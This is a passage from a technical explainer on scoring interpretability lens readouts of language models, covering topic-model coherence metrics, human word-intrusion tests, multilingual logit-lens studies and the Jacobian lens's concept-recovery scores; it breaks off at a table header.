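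Chang and colleagues' second test, topic intrusion, does involve a target. A participant sees the title and opening sentences of a document along with four topics, each represented by eight words. Three are the topics the model weights most heavily for that document, and the participant has to find the fourth, an intruder. A coherent topic about fruit would be easy to reject for an article on planets. CTM generally did worse on this test too. Participants' choices matched the model's topic assignments closely for the article "Lindy Hop", which is about one dance, and poorly for "Book", which covers history, science and commerce. A broad target makes relatedness harder to judge even when the word lists are clear.

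Later work mostly adopted word intrusion and coherence formulas, which need only a topic's word list. This is often reasonable for topic models, because a topic is drawn from the whole collection and has no single correct subject. A lens readout comes from one position in one prompt, so there is usually something to compare it with.

### When the formulas and the readers disagree

NPMI became the standard score because it correlated with human judgments of topics from older models such as LDA. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed forty papers that proposed newer, neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics, but none included a systematic human evaluation.

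They then compared LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM, on *New York Times* and Wikipedia text. At least fifteen people judged each topic, either by finding an intruder or by rating the words' relatedness on a three-point scale. D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI. People were better at finding intruders in D-VAE's topics, but they rated the words in LDA's topics as more related.

With Wikipedia as the reference corpus, NPMI correlated moderately with human judgments across topics, with rank correlations of 0.40 for intrusion results and 0.44 for ratings. But choosing between models requires more than a moderate correlation. Hoyle and colleagues repeatedly drew two sets of 50 topics, treated them as the output of two models, and tested for differences in both the automatic and the human scores. Even for the best automatic scores, about a fifth of the significant differences corresponded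 to no meaningful difference in the human scores.

Part of the explanation is that NPMI gives high scores to obscure lists. One D-VAE topic consisted of stock-market abbreviations such as "6mo", "otc" and "qtr", which constantly appear together in financial tables. It had an NPMI of 0.56 and an average rating of 1.60 out of 3. Another D-VAE topic, which included "medicaid", "medicare", "hospitals" and "uninsured", had an NPMI of only 0.13 but an average rating of 2.80, and 96 percent of people found the intruder. NPMI can be low for related words because they don't necessarily occur within ten words of each other.

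Human readers can also miss how words are related. An LDA topic with "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker" accurately summarizes real-estate listings, but only 23 percent of people found its intruder. Participants said they knew the words over 90 percent of the time for LDA and ETM, and about 70 percent of the time for D-VAE. Excluding answers from people who didn't know the words raised D-VAE's human scores, but the automatic scores still exaggerated the differences between models. Specialists and laypeople can disagree about whether a list makes sense, and either group may be the wrong judges for a given use.

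Lim and Lauw (2023) offer a partial reply in *Large-Scale Correlation Analysis of Automated Metrics for Topic Models*, a large comparison that used a new way of sampling topics and an extensive user study. They found some correlation between automatic coherence and human judgment, especially with general-purpose corpora. This is compatible with the results of Hoyle and colleagues, who also found positive correlations.

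Automatic scores are harder to match to human judgments on specialist text. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested six families of topic model on 16,917 articles from philosophy of science journals, with philosophy students as annotators. Their automatic score was C_v, which builds a vector of NPMI values for each top word and compares the vectors by cosine. Choosing a model by C_v would have selected Top2Vec, which had the highest score (0.72 to 0.80, depending on the number of topics) but the lowest intrusion accuracy, 69 percent. BERTopic had the second-lowest C_v, 0.52 to 0.62, and the highest intrusion accuracy, 90 percent. The rank correlation between the two measures across the six families works out at −0.6, but six families are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the confidence intervals are wide.

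Prouteau and colleagues also found that people did slightly worse when the intruder was similar in meaning to the real topic words (a correlation of −0.15). Correcting for this didn't change the order of the families. A lens evaluation that uses intruders or control targets has the same problem, because "Neptune" is a much harder control for "Mars" than "banana" is.

In another task, the annotators saw eight words and had to say whether they came from one topic or two. The two-topic sets combined topics that were close in meaning. Agreement beyond chance was 0.27, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.69 for word intrusion. So readers who are fairly good at finding one stray word can still have trouble telling a single topic from a mix of two similar ones.

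### Reading the weights of GPT-2

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, brought human annotation of word lists to transformers. They studied the feed-forward layers, another name for the multilayer perceptrons. Such a layer's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …

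The weights m depend on the input, and the vectors v are part of the trained model. Multiplying one of these vectors by the unembedding matrix gives every token a score, as the logit lens does for a hidden state. For one vector in GPT-2, the highest-scoring tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi".

Graduate students in language processing examined the top 30 tokens of ten vectors per layer, for a total of 120 vectors from GPT-2 and 160 from WikiLM. They marked any pattern that covered at least four of a vector's 30 tokens and labeled it as semantic (mammals, for example) or syntactic (past-tense verbs). For WikiLM, they had an extra label for names. WikiLM has a vocabulary of whole words, while GPT-2's includes word pieces.

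Four tokens out of 30 is a low bar, and people are good at finding patterns. Geva and colleagues therefore had the students annotate random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real ones:

| Share of top-30 tokens that fit a pattern | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Real vectors | 36.7% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole layer outputs, without function words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

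For a real vector in GPT-2, about 11 of the 30 tokens fit a pattern, compared with about 5 for a random vector. Without the random baseline, one might have taken those 5 tokens as evidence of a concept. The difference is larger for semantic patterns alone, which covered 24.9 percent of GPT-2's tokens for real vectors and 4 percent for random ones. In WikiLM, the random vectors produced no semantic or syntactic patterns, so the 22.7 percent of their tokens that fit a pattern must be names.

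Whole layer outputs scored below the random vectors when the count excluded function words and punctuation. Including them raised the GPT-2 figure from 11.8 to 46 percent, so whether a layer's output looks like noise or a fairly coherent list depends on whether commas and "the" count as a concept.

Geva and colleagues think their figures are underestimates. Each annotation took eight and a half minutes on average, and the lists were full of rare words, homonyms and word pieces with no context to explain them. Some patterns also require unusual knowledge, such as "villages in Europe near rivers". There is good reason to expect that annotators missed patterns, but if such unusual patterns count, a determined annotator can also find one in a random list. Only the difference between these figures and those for random vectors is therefore informative.

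The annotation measures coherence, because a fixed vector has no prompt and so no target. A list of drinks suggests that the vector promotes words about drinks. Claiming that a particular hidden state is about drinks would also require checking the model's input.

### The Vocabulary Cluster Score

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) replaces human annotators with an automatic score based on cosine similarity. It applies singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions ordered by strength, to the unembedding matrix. Each direction ranks the whole vocabulary. The Vocabulary Cluster Score (VCS) takes a direction's top 20 tokens and averages the cosine similarity over all 190 pairs of their rows in the unembedding matrix.

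Miyashita introduced VCS for these directions, not for lens readouts, but both produce ranked lists of tokens. Ranking tokens along one of the directions gives the same order as applying the logit lens to a normalized hidden state that points that way. One can therefore calculate VCS for any readout, which is appealing because it requires no annotators, reference corpus or second model.

Some of the high scores reflect shared meaning, but many don't. In GPT-OSS-120B, the highest score, 0.30, is for punctuation and words like "and" and "the". A list of numbers only, which Miyashita describes as "semantically degenerate", scores 0.28. Software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies" score 0.19, and a list of nouns including "Colours", "Ages" and "Batteries" scores only 0.10. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, lists of Korean characters that share a script but not a meaning score above 0.6. In Gemma-2-2B,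 words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling have the highest score, 0.88, while adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably", which do have related meanings, score only 0.28.

Miyashita acknowledges that VCS can reflect script or grammatical function as well as meaning, and reads the tokens to tell which. The argument for using rows of the model's own unembedding matrix is that two tokens with similar rows get similar scores from any hidden state, so the model treats them as interchangeable. This is true, but the similarity between rows stays the same whatever the model is processing.

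### Coherent by construction

The logit lens ranks a token highly when its row points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state. Rows that point toward the same state also tend to point in similar directions to each other. A score based on the cosines between those rows therefore partly measures how the lens selected them.

The size of the effect is easy to work out. Scale every row and the state to length 1, and suppose that each top token's row has cosine c with the state. Each row then consists of a part along the state, with length c, and a remainder at right angles to it. For two rows,

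cos(w_a, w_b) = c² + (product of the two remainders)

If the remainders are unrelated, their products average about zero, so the mean cosine is about c². With c = 0.5, twenty otherwise unrelated tokens would score about 0.25, which is also Qwen's average VCS over its first 30 directions. Negative products could lower this score only slightly, because the mean cosine of k tokens is at least c² − (1 − c²)/(k − 1), or 0.21 in this example.

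So a readout can beat a random sample of the vocabulary on this score without containing any recognizable concept. A fairer comparison is with other top-20 lists from the same lens, such as those for random vectors, because the lens selected their tokens in the same way. The lists should also be matched on c, since a random direction may align less closely with its top tokens than a real hidden state does. Even then, a difference would show only that the rows cluster more tightly than the selection explains, which could happen if the list contains capitalized, lowercase and plural forms of a single word.

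Geva and colleagues selected their tokens in the same way, but human annotators decided whether the tokens shared a concept. Because the annotators didn't use the unembedding matrix to judge this, the gap between real and random vectors is some evidence about meaning.

### Vectors from outside the model

The obvious remedy is to take the vectors from a different model. Prouteau and colleagues suggest this for topic models, arguing that a large pretrained embedding model reflects general knowledge that a specialist corpus lacks. For a lens, using a different model removes the direct circularity because its vectors were not used to choose the tokens.

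An outside embedding model is still not fully independent of the language model, because both learn from which words occur together and may share associations that a person wouldn't accept. Hoyle and colleagues point out a similar problem with topic models. Word vectors trained on text are closely connected to PMI, so a topic model that uses them could get good NPMI scores without explaining its documents well to a reader. A random baseline is also still necessary with an outside model, as Belrose and colleagues' test with shuffled weights showed.

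A more practical problem is that outside word vectors cover words, but many tokens in a readout are not words. Şenel and colleagues removed all digits and punctuation from their text and lowercased it before training, so their vectors have no entry for "8". Chang and colleagues removed proper nouns, which would have excluded "Mars", because early participants needed too much encyclopedic knowledge.

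Word fragments are harder to handle than missing words. In the GPT-2 example from *interpreting GPT*, "oreceptor" made sense only as the end of "autoreceptor". A dictionary of word vectors is unlikely to contain it. An embedding model that accepts any string will return a vector for it, but without taking the preceding "aut" into account. Joining the fragment to its context first would help, but someone would then have to decide what the completed word is.

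Many models have vectors for numbers, but these vectors may not make the right distinctions. "Eight" and "six" are both small numbers and occur in similar sentences, so an outside model is likely to place them close together. Only "eight" correctly answers the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has, but "six" would get nearly the same relatedness score.

How a scorer treats tokens that have no vector in the outside embedding model can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose a readout is "Mars", "Venus", "loc", "euw" and "4", and only the two planets have vectors, with a cosine of 0.6. If the scorer drops the other three tokens, one pair remains and the list scores 0.60. If it keeps them and counts every pair without a cosine as zero, the average over all ten pairs is 0.06.

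## Translation prompts: the right meaning in another language

Translation prompts fix the meaning in advance, so a scorer can check a readout with a bilingual dictionary and doesn't need word vectors to judge relatedness. For example, when a model has to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese, the correct answer is 花, which means "flower" in English. If "flower" is the top token in a middle layer's readout, the readout has the right meaning even though "flower" is not the correct next token.

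### One meaning, several languages

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) built such prompts for Llama-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. English made up about 90 percent of the models' training text and Chinese only 0.13 percent, so the team wanted to know whether the models use English as an intermediate step when answering in another language. A translation prompt gives four French words with their Chinese equivalents (virtue, seat, snow and mountain in the published example), followed by "fleur", the label for Chinese and an opening quotation mark. The next token should be 花.

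The two other tasks were repetition, in which the model only has to copy a word, and cloze, in which it has to fill a gap in a sentence. In one cloze prompt, the missing word is "flower", described as something people often give as a gift and can find in gardens. The cloze prompts are a useful check because they don't contain a word for "flower" in any language, so if "flower" appears in the readout, it can't be a translation of a word in the prompt.

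Wendler and colleagues chose the words by searching Llama-2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for Chinese words that take a single token and have a single-token English translation. They used 139 of these, mostly nouns. They translated the words into German, French and Russian with a machine translation service, including the cloze sentence as context so that the service would pick the right sense of an ambiguous word. They then dropped any translation that starts with the same token as the English word, such as "photographier", which starts with "photo". This left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

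They applied the logit lens at the last position of each prompt and added up probability separately for each language:

P(English) = sum of q(t) over every token t that could begin the English word

Here q is the readout. For "flower", the sum includes "flower", "flow", "fl" and "f", with and without a leading space. For 花, it includes the character's own token and the first of the three bytes that encode it, because Llama-2 can also spell out a character byte by byte. The totals for English and Chinese don't have to add up to 1, since other words can also have some of the probability.

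The tuned lens would have been a poor choice here because it is trained to turn an English-like state into the final Chinese prediction. As Wendler and colleagues put it, this would "optimize away" the English-like states they were looking for.

### Nothing, then English, then Chinese

In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English equivalent gets any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply. The Chinese word's probability grows slowly, overtakes the English word's late and jumps in the last five layers. The pattern holds for the translation and cloze tasks at all three model sizes. On the 353 prompts that translate into Chinese from German, French or Russian, the source-language word has a probability of zero at every layer, so the readouts don't simply repeat the prompt.

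Wendler and colleagues divide the 80 layers of the 70-billion-parameter model into three phases. Through layer 40, the readout's entropy is about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. From layer 41 to layer 70, English dominates and entropy falls to between 1 and 2 bits, equivalent to a choice between two to four equally likely tokens. Chinese dominates from layer 71 on.

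The low entropy means that the readout's probability is concentrated on a handful of tokens. This helps to rule out the explanation that "flower" gains only because the state favors English tokens in general, which would raise thousands of other English words too. The curves also track the correct word in particular. Wendler and colleagues did find, however, that states tend to favor a whole language as well as the specific word.

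The logit lens decodes no fitting tokens in the first half of the layers, but the model may already have recognized the word by then.

Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, gave similar results. Translation into Estonian did too, although Llama-2-7B was much worse at it. The main exception was the repetition task in Chinese, where the probability of the Chinese word rose at the same time as that of the English word or earlier.

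### Adding up a meaning

Wendler and colleagues plot each language separately because they want to compare languages. To ask only whether a readout has the right meaning, one can add the languages together. Let S be a set of tokens that share the target's meaning. The meaning-set probability is

M(S) = sum of q(t) over every token t in S

In an invented example, a middle layer gives these probabilities for the "fleur" prompt: 0.40 to "flower" with a leading space, 0.10 to "flower" without one, 0.05 to "blossom", 0.03 to the Spanish "flor" and 0.02 to 花. The final token, 花, has only 0.02, but the set of all five tokens has 0.60.

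If the model's output puts all its probability on 花, the KL divergence of this readout is −ln 0.02, or 3.91 nats. A readout that gives 0.02 to 花 and the other 0.98 to punctuation has the same KL divergence, but its meaning-set probability is 0.02 instead of 0.60. Treating the whole set as a single item lowers the first readout's KL divergence to −ln 0.60, or 0.51 nats, and leaves the punctuation readout's at 3.91. Meaning-set probability therefore measures agreement with the model's output, ignoring differences between words for the same thing.

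Adding tokens to the set can never lower the score, and a set that contains the whole vocabulary always scores 1. The measure therefore needs a control set of similar size, in the same languages. The other words in the prompt are good candidates. "Mountain" appears in the prompt, in French and in Chinese, so a readout that reflected only the prompt's format and vocabulary would be likely to favor it too. With invented numbers again, the comparison might look like this:

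| Meaning | English | Chinese | Spanish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Mountain | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The 0.55 difference between the row totals is evidence about meaning, while the split of the 0.60 between the columns is evidence about language. A readout can be reliable about meaning but misleading about language, or the reverse.

### Which tokens belong in the set

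In the experiments on Llama-2, the vocabulary search, the translation software and the filter for shared beginnings determined most of the list of accepted words before anyone looked at a readout. This prevents a researcher from adding whatever words happen to turn up, but it also leaves out legitimate ones. "Blossom" would not count under Wendler and colleagues' method, and they suggest that including synonyms might improve the results on the Estonian cloze task, where Llama-2-7B ends with a success rate of zero.

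Word fragments cause the opposite error. The token "f" counts toward "flower", but it could also be the start of "fire" or "foot". The first byte of 花 is also the first byte of 4,096 characters. This probably matters little for Chinese, since every word in the set has its own token. It matters more for Russian, where only 13 percent of the words have their own token and most of the score has to come from fragments. A stricter scorer could require enough of the word to identify it, but it would miss cases where the model is about to spell out "flower" from "f".

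Even a complete word can be ambiguous. The French "siège" in the example prompt means a seat, but it can also mean a siege. The Chinese character for "virtue" in the same prompt is also the first character of the word for Germany. A scorer who sees that character in a readout can't tell from the token alone whether it means "virtue" or is the start of "Germany".

Shared spellings make it impossible to tell which language a token belongs to. "Fleur" and "flower" both start with "fl", so that fragment would count for both languages if the model had to answer in French. The filter removes such pairs when the question is about language. They don't distort meaning-set probability, as long as the scorer counts each token only once.

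The vocabulary also biases the comparison toward English. If a language has no single token for a word, the lens can show the whole English word but only a piece of the word in that language. Wendler and colleagues noticed that the detour through English seems weaker where single tokens are available, as in the Chinese repetition task. Some of the English in middle readouts may therefore appear because the tokenizer keeps those words whole.

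### From single words to sentences

Unlike most text, the Llama-2 prompts each have one right answer. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the logit lens while models wrote their own sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. Each of four open models (Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B) generated 720 sentences. The target at each position is the word the model went on to write, and that word counts as "routed through English" if an English equivalent appears among the tokens decoded from the intermediate layers.

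In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continues a French sentence about a boat. "Water", "lake" and "sun" appear in the middle layers before the model writes "eau", "lac" and "soleil". No English equivalent appears before the grammatical words "du" and "le". More generally, nouns and verbs often pass through English, while prepositions and determiners seldom do in Aya and Llama.

The overall share depends on the model. For Mandarin, it was 71 percent of generated words in Gemma, 69 percent in Mixtral, 55 percent in Llama and 41 percent in Aya. Averaged over the four languages, it was 68 percent in Mixtral and 55 percent in Llama. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, while Gemma's concentrated on English, which fits the idea that more varied training reduces the detour. But that idea doesn't explain the gap between Mixtral and Llama, since French and German are major training languages for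 both.

No word list could cover everything a model might write, so Schut and colleagues used GPT-4o as an LLM judge to decide whether decoded tokens were related to the target. It received the generated word, its context and a list of decoded English tokens, and graded the best match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). Grades of 4 and 5 counted as matches. The worked examples in the instructions show how much the result depends on the judge's standards. "How" gets a 4 for the Dutch "waarop" ("on which"), but "vessel" gets a 3 for "vaas" ("vase"), so it doesn't count.

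The researchers checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, which tests whether the grades are sensible but not how often matches occur by chance. The lists in the worked examples have 11 to 14 entries, and one good entry is enough for a match. Common words and words suggested by the rest of the sentence could therefore match without being related to the word being written. Giving the judge a list decoded from another sentence would measure this effect. Until then, the differences between nouns and determiners, or between Aya and Gemma, are more informative than a figure such as 55 percent alone, although the rate of chance matches could also differ between those groups.

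Shared spellings are a larger problem here because the models generate the words. "Water" is spelled the same in Dutch and English, so the lens can't show which language it belongs to. Schut and colleagues mark the share of cases that such words could explain. In their separate list of target words for the steering experiments, they count no overlap between English and German, but "Bus", "Taxi" and "Film" differ from the English words only in their capital letter. A scorer who converts everything to lowercase would have to count them as overlaps.

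Timing also complicates scoring. While Llama wrote a Dutch sentence, "growing" appeared in the readouts several tokens before the model wrote "kweken" ("to grow"). Comparing that readout with only the next word would count it as wrong in both meaning and language, even though it matches the meaning of a word later in the sentence.

### Does "flower" mean that the model is thinking in English?

The two teams see similar readouts but disagree about what they mean. Wendler and colleagues argue that the middle layers represent language-independent concepts. They think English words rank highest because, after training on so much English, their rows in the unembedding matrix lie closer to those concepts.

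Part of the paper's evidence is token energy, which measures how strongly a hidden state aligns with the unembedding rows overall, relative to a typical token's own row. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it stays at around 20 percent until layer 70, then rises to about 30 percent as Chinese becomes dominant. So even while the lens gives "flower" a high probability, most of the state points in directions that barely affect the lens's output. Those directions could encode the target language, the context or anything else that later layers use. A meaning-set probability of 0.60 describes only the part of the state that the lens reads, so it doesn't mean that 60 percent of the whole state is about flowers.

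Schut and colleagues think the middle layers are closer to English than this suggests. They used sentences in each language to make steering vectors for topics such as animals, then checked whether the vectors led the model to use the intended word. Vectors from English sentences generally worked best, even when the output was in another language. The researchers argue that if the concepts were fully shared across languages, the language of the source sentences shouldn't matter.

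That is a good argument against a perfectly neutral space, but it doesn't establish that the model computes in English. A model trained on far more English may produce cleaner vectors from English sentences. The topic vectors from different languages were also quite similar, with cosines of about 0.8. In another experiment, without a lens, they blended the hidden states for the same question about a capital city in two languages. Accuracy usually stayed between the model's accuracies in the two languages, and the blend mostly affected the answer's language. This suggests that a state's meaning and its language are at least partly separable.

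### Two languages from one hidden state

*Sparse Readout Prism* raises a more basic objection to inferring a model's internal language from a lens's readout. Some lenses must be fitted to a collection of texts, and the language of those texts can determine the language of the readout.

The main experiments use the Jacobian lens, which transforms the hidden state with a matrix averaged over the fitting texts. The researchers fitted one lens on 100 English web texts and another on 100 Chinese ones. They then applied both to the same hidden states, so any difference between the readouts had to come from the lenses. The states came from 80 prompts, at four layers each of Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B.

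When Qwen is prompted in Chinese for the capital of the UK, the English-fitted lens ranks "London" first at layer 26, while the Chinese-fitted lens ranks 伦敦 ("London" in Chinese) first. The two lenses' top tokens differed on 51 to 80 percent of prompts in Qwen, depending on the layer, and on 64 to 100 percent in Ministral.

Two lenses could also disagree because 100 texts are too few for a stable fit, so the researchers fitted pairs of Ministral lenses on separate sets of texts in the same language. These pairs disagreed on only 1 to 10 percent of prompts. When the researchers refitted Qwen's English and Chinese lenses on 300 texts each, the disagreement was about the same. English and German lenses also disagreed after words with related spellings were excluded, so the disagreement isn't just due to different alphabets. Simpler linear lenses related to the tuned lens showed the same disagreement.

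For each Qwen prompt, the researchers also recorded which script was most common among the top tokens across layers. On 39 of the 80 prompts, the script was Latin with the English-fitted lens and Chinese with the Chinese-fitted one. This split did not occur on prompts where the expected answer was a digit or a name that is the same in both languages. The split was less frequent with 300 texts per lens, and the standard recipe for the Jacobian lens uses around 1,000, so it is uncertain how often the split would occur with fully fitted lenses.

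This is probably because the matrix reflects what the later layers usually do with a concept in the fitting texts. They turn the idea of London into "London" in English text and into 伦敦 in Chinese text. A lens averaged over text in one language would then apply the same conversion to every state it decodes.

If a lens fitted on Chinese can return Chinese tokens from the same states that another lens decodes into English, the language of the tokens doesn't establish which language the intermediate computation happens in. This undermines the inference by Gurnee and colleagues, who took English tokens in Jacobian-lens readouts for a Chinese prompt as evidence that the computation happens in English.

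Claims about meaning are better supported. *Sparse Readout Prism* expresses each row of the unembedding matrix as a combination of features, which are directions that related tokens can share. It splits a token's score into contributions from those features. "London" and 伦敦 have separate rows, but at layer 26 the same feature contributes most to both scores. The table shows how often the lenses' top tokens differed and how often the same feature contributed most to each lens's top token, as ranges across the four layers. All the lenses in the table are Jacobian lenses fitted on 100 texts.

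| Fitting languages | Different top token | Same largest feature |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral, English and Chinese | 64–100% | 44–78% |
| Ministral, same language twice | 1–10% | 84–99% |
| Qwen, English and Chinese | 51–80% | 26–75% |
| Qwen, English and German | 29–80% | 36–81% |

A shared feature could reflect something trivial, such as capitalization, but the researchers also compared the full lists of feature contributions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.70 for English and Chinese lenses applied to the same state, and below 0.10 for different concepts from the same kind of task. Most of the overlap must therefore be specific to the concept.

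The support is weaker at the earliest layers tested. At layer 21 of Qwen, the lenses gave different top tokens on 80 percent of prompts and had the same largest feature on only 26 percent. Across all four layers, when the top tokens differed in Qwen, the largest feature was the same only 44 percent of the time, so one can't assume that differing tokens express the same meaning in two languages.

A more direct test would use meaning-set probability, adding the probabilities of "London" and 伦敦 under each lens and doing the same for a control such as Paris. If the English-fitted lens gave "London" 0.50 and 伦敦 0.05, and the Chinese-fitted lens gave them 0.05 and 0.50, both totals would be 0.55. The choice of fitting texts would then have changed the language but not the meaning.

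The logit lens isn't fitted to a corpus, so this objection doesn't apply directly to the results from Llama-2 or from Schut and colleagues' four models. The English in those readouts comes from the hidden states and the models' own unembedding matrices. But training also shaped those matrices, and on Wendler and colleagues' account, an English token can outrank its Chinese equivalent simply because its row lies closer to the concept.

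## Recovering a known intermediate concept: the Jacobian lens tests

In a translation prompt, the target concept means the same as the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked instead for concepts that the answer leaves out, such as Mars in a prompt about the color of the fourth planet. Of the three lenses they compared, their own Jacobian lens found these concepts most reliably and the tuned lens did worst. The ranking was reversed for next-token agreement.

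### An average derivative

The tuned lens learns which predictions usually follow from a hidden state. The Jacobian lens relies on a different relationship, which is how the output changes when the state changes. Imagine nudging one number in the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, then running the rest of the model. Every number in the final state shifts slightly, both at position t and at later positions. Dividing each shift by the size of the nudge gives a derivative, and a Jacobian is the table of derivatives for every pair of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues average these tables:

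J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onward, and 1,000 text sequences of 128 tokens each. The lens multiplies a hidden state by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual last step:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. The product W_U J_ℓ has one row per vocabulary token, and each row is the direction the lens assigns to that token.

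To see why the averaging matters, suppose that some direction at a middle layer represents Mars. Moving the activation slightly in that direction raises the scores of "Mars" and "red", at the current position or a later one, by amounts that depend on the prompt. The numbers in this example are invented.

| The prompt asks for | Effect on "Mars" | Effect on "red" |
|---|---|---|
| The planet's color | 0.8 | 0.9 |
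| The number of its moons | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| The Roman god it is named after | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.3 |

On the color prompt alone, the push raises "red" more than "Mars", so a lens made from that prompt would label the direction "red". Averaged across all three prompts, the push raises "Mars" more. Averaging therefore separates what a state generally makes the model more likely to say from how the model uses that state in one context. Including later positions also helps, because a model may compute a concept well before it is likely to write it.

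The matrix is an approximation because derivatives describe small changes, and the later layers may respond differently to the whole state. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the readouts are mostly noise. But fitting the lens takes no labels and little text. About 100 sequences are enough for a usable lens, according to the notes for *jacobian-lens*, the code Anthropic released with the paper.

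The introductory article *J-Space* (2026) compares the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, the readouts start with possible next words such as "been" and "not", and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layers 22 to 24, before the readout changes to "legs" and "claws".

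### Six kinds of hidden step

Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts to compare the lenses on more than a few examples. The table gives an example of each kind, taken from their other experiments and from the R-lens post.

| Set | Example | Intermediate concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop | The color of the planet fourth from the Sun | Mars |
| Order of operations | (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 | 21 |
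| Multilingual | The antonym of 小 ("small"), asked in Chinese | big |
| Poetry | A couplet whose first line ends in "night" | fight |
| Association | A woman whom strangers photograph at the grocery store | fame |
| Typo | A sentence that misspells "restaurant" | restaurant |

For each prompt, the researchers chose in advance which concept to look for and at which token position. Each concept is a single-token word that doesn't appear in the prompt and isn't the token the model predicts next.

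A lens therefore gets no credit for repeating words from the prompt or for giving the answer early. Of the three invented readouts of the planet prompt, only the middle one, which ranks "Mars" first, gets full credit. The late one gets no credit for ranking the answer, "red", first.

But the rule applies to tokens, and two different tokens can have the same meaning. In the antonym example, "big" is the English word for the answer, 大. Translations of words in the prompt can also pass. *The Jacobian lens*, a tutorial that runs a fitted lens on the small open model Qwen3.5-0.8B in the reader's browser, includes a French prompt meaning "The season after summer is". At its best layer, the Jacobian lens ranks "season" second, while the logit lens ranks it 999th or worse in the middle of the model. The lenses do differ here, but "season" is a translation of a word in the prompt. The model also gets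 the question wrong, giving 67 percent probability to "année" ("year") and only 2 percent to "automne" ("autumn"), although the Jacobian lens ranks the English "autumn" ninth at one layer.

In the poetry set, the concept is a rhyme word that is not the next token, but the model writes it a few words later. The Jacobian lens averages effects on later tokens, so its design gives it an advantage on this set.

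The rule also gives credit for words that merely fit the topic. A lens that listed the eight planets for every astronomy question would always have Mars in its top eight. Scoring "Neptune" on the same prompt as a control would show how much credit a lens can get this way.

### From ranks to a score

Gurnee and colleagues count a concept as recovered at k if it is among the top k tokens at any layer. They plot pass@k against log k and scale the area under the curve so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1.

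One can work out what a single prompt adds to this score. Let r be the concept's best rank at any layer, and K the largest k on the plot. For this prompt, pass@k is 0 when k is less than r, and 1 from r onward. The horizontal axis runs from log 1, which is 0, to log K, and the curve has a height of 1 between log r and log K. So the prompt contributes

(log K − log r) / log K = 1 − log r / log K

and the score is the average contribution. With a K of 1,000, chosen here for illustration, a best rank of 1 contributes 1, rank 10 contributes 0.67, rank 100 contributes 0.33, and rank 1,000 or worse contributes nothing. The five prompts used earlier to explain pass@k had targets at ranks 1, 4, 9, 60 and 3,000. They contribute 1, 0.80, 0.68, 0.41 and 0, for a score of 0.58.

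Because of the logarithm, a fall from rank 1 to rank 10 lowers the score as much as a fall from rank 100 to rank 1,000, though someone reading the lists would notice only the first. Very different lenses can also get the same score. A lens that ranks half the concepts first and misses the rest entirely scores 0.50, and so does a lens that puts every concept at about rank 32, where a person reading the top ten tokens would never see it. Reporting pass@10 alongside the area would distinguish these two lenses.

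The score also depends on K. The five prompts score 0.47 with a K of 100, 0.58 with a K of 1,000, and 0.66 with a K of 10,000. Scores from two sources are comparable only if both used the same K.

Taking the best layer gives each lens many chances to rank the target highly by luck. With 25 layers and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, independent random rankings would put the target in the top 10 of at least one layer only 0.25 percent of the time, but in the top 1,000 about 22 percent of the time. Their expected score, again with a K of 1,000, is about 0.03. Luck of this kind can't explain a large difference between lenses, because each gets the same number of chances, but it makes scores of a few hundredths hard to interpret. The best-layer rule also ignores the order in which concepts appear. A lens that showed "red" first and "Mars" in a later layer would score as well as one that showed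 "Mars" first, as the reasoning requires.

### The order of the lenses reverses

Sonnet 4.5's readouts for the planet prompt show how the lenses differ. Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The Jacobian lens's top token is "color" at first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward, though "Mars" appears at lower ranks in some of its readouts.

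The Jacobian lens had the highest score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on multihop and association prompts and large on the other four sets. The small lead on multihop prompts makes sense given the best-layer rule, since the logit lens often recovers "Mars" too, but at a later layer.

The tuned lens ranked last and recovered almost none of the intermediate concepts on association and poetry prompts. Those prompts are read out at a period or the end of a line, where the next token carries little information about the content, so a lens that predicts the next token recovers little of that content.

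| | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
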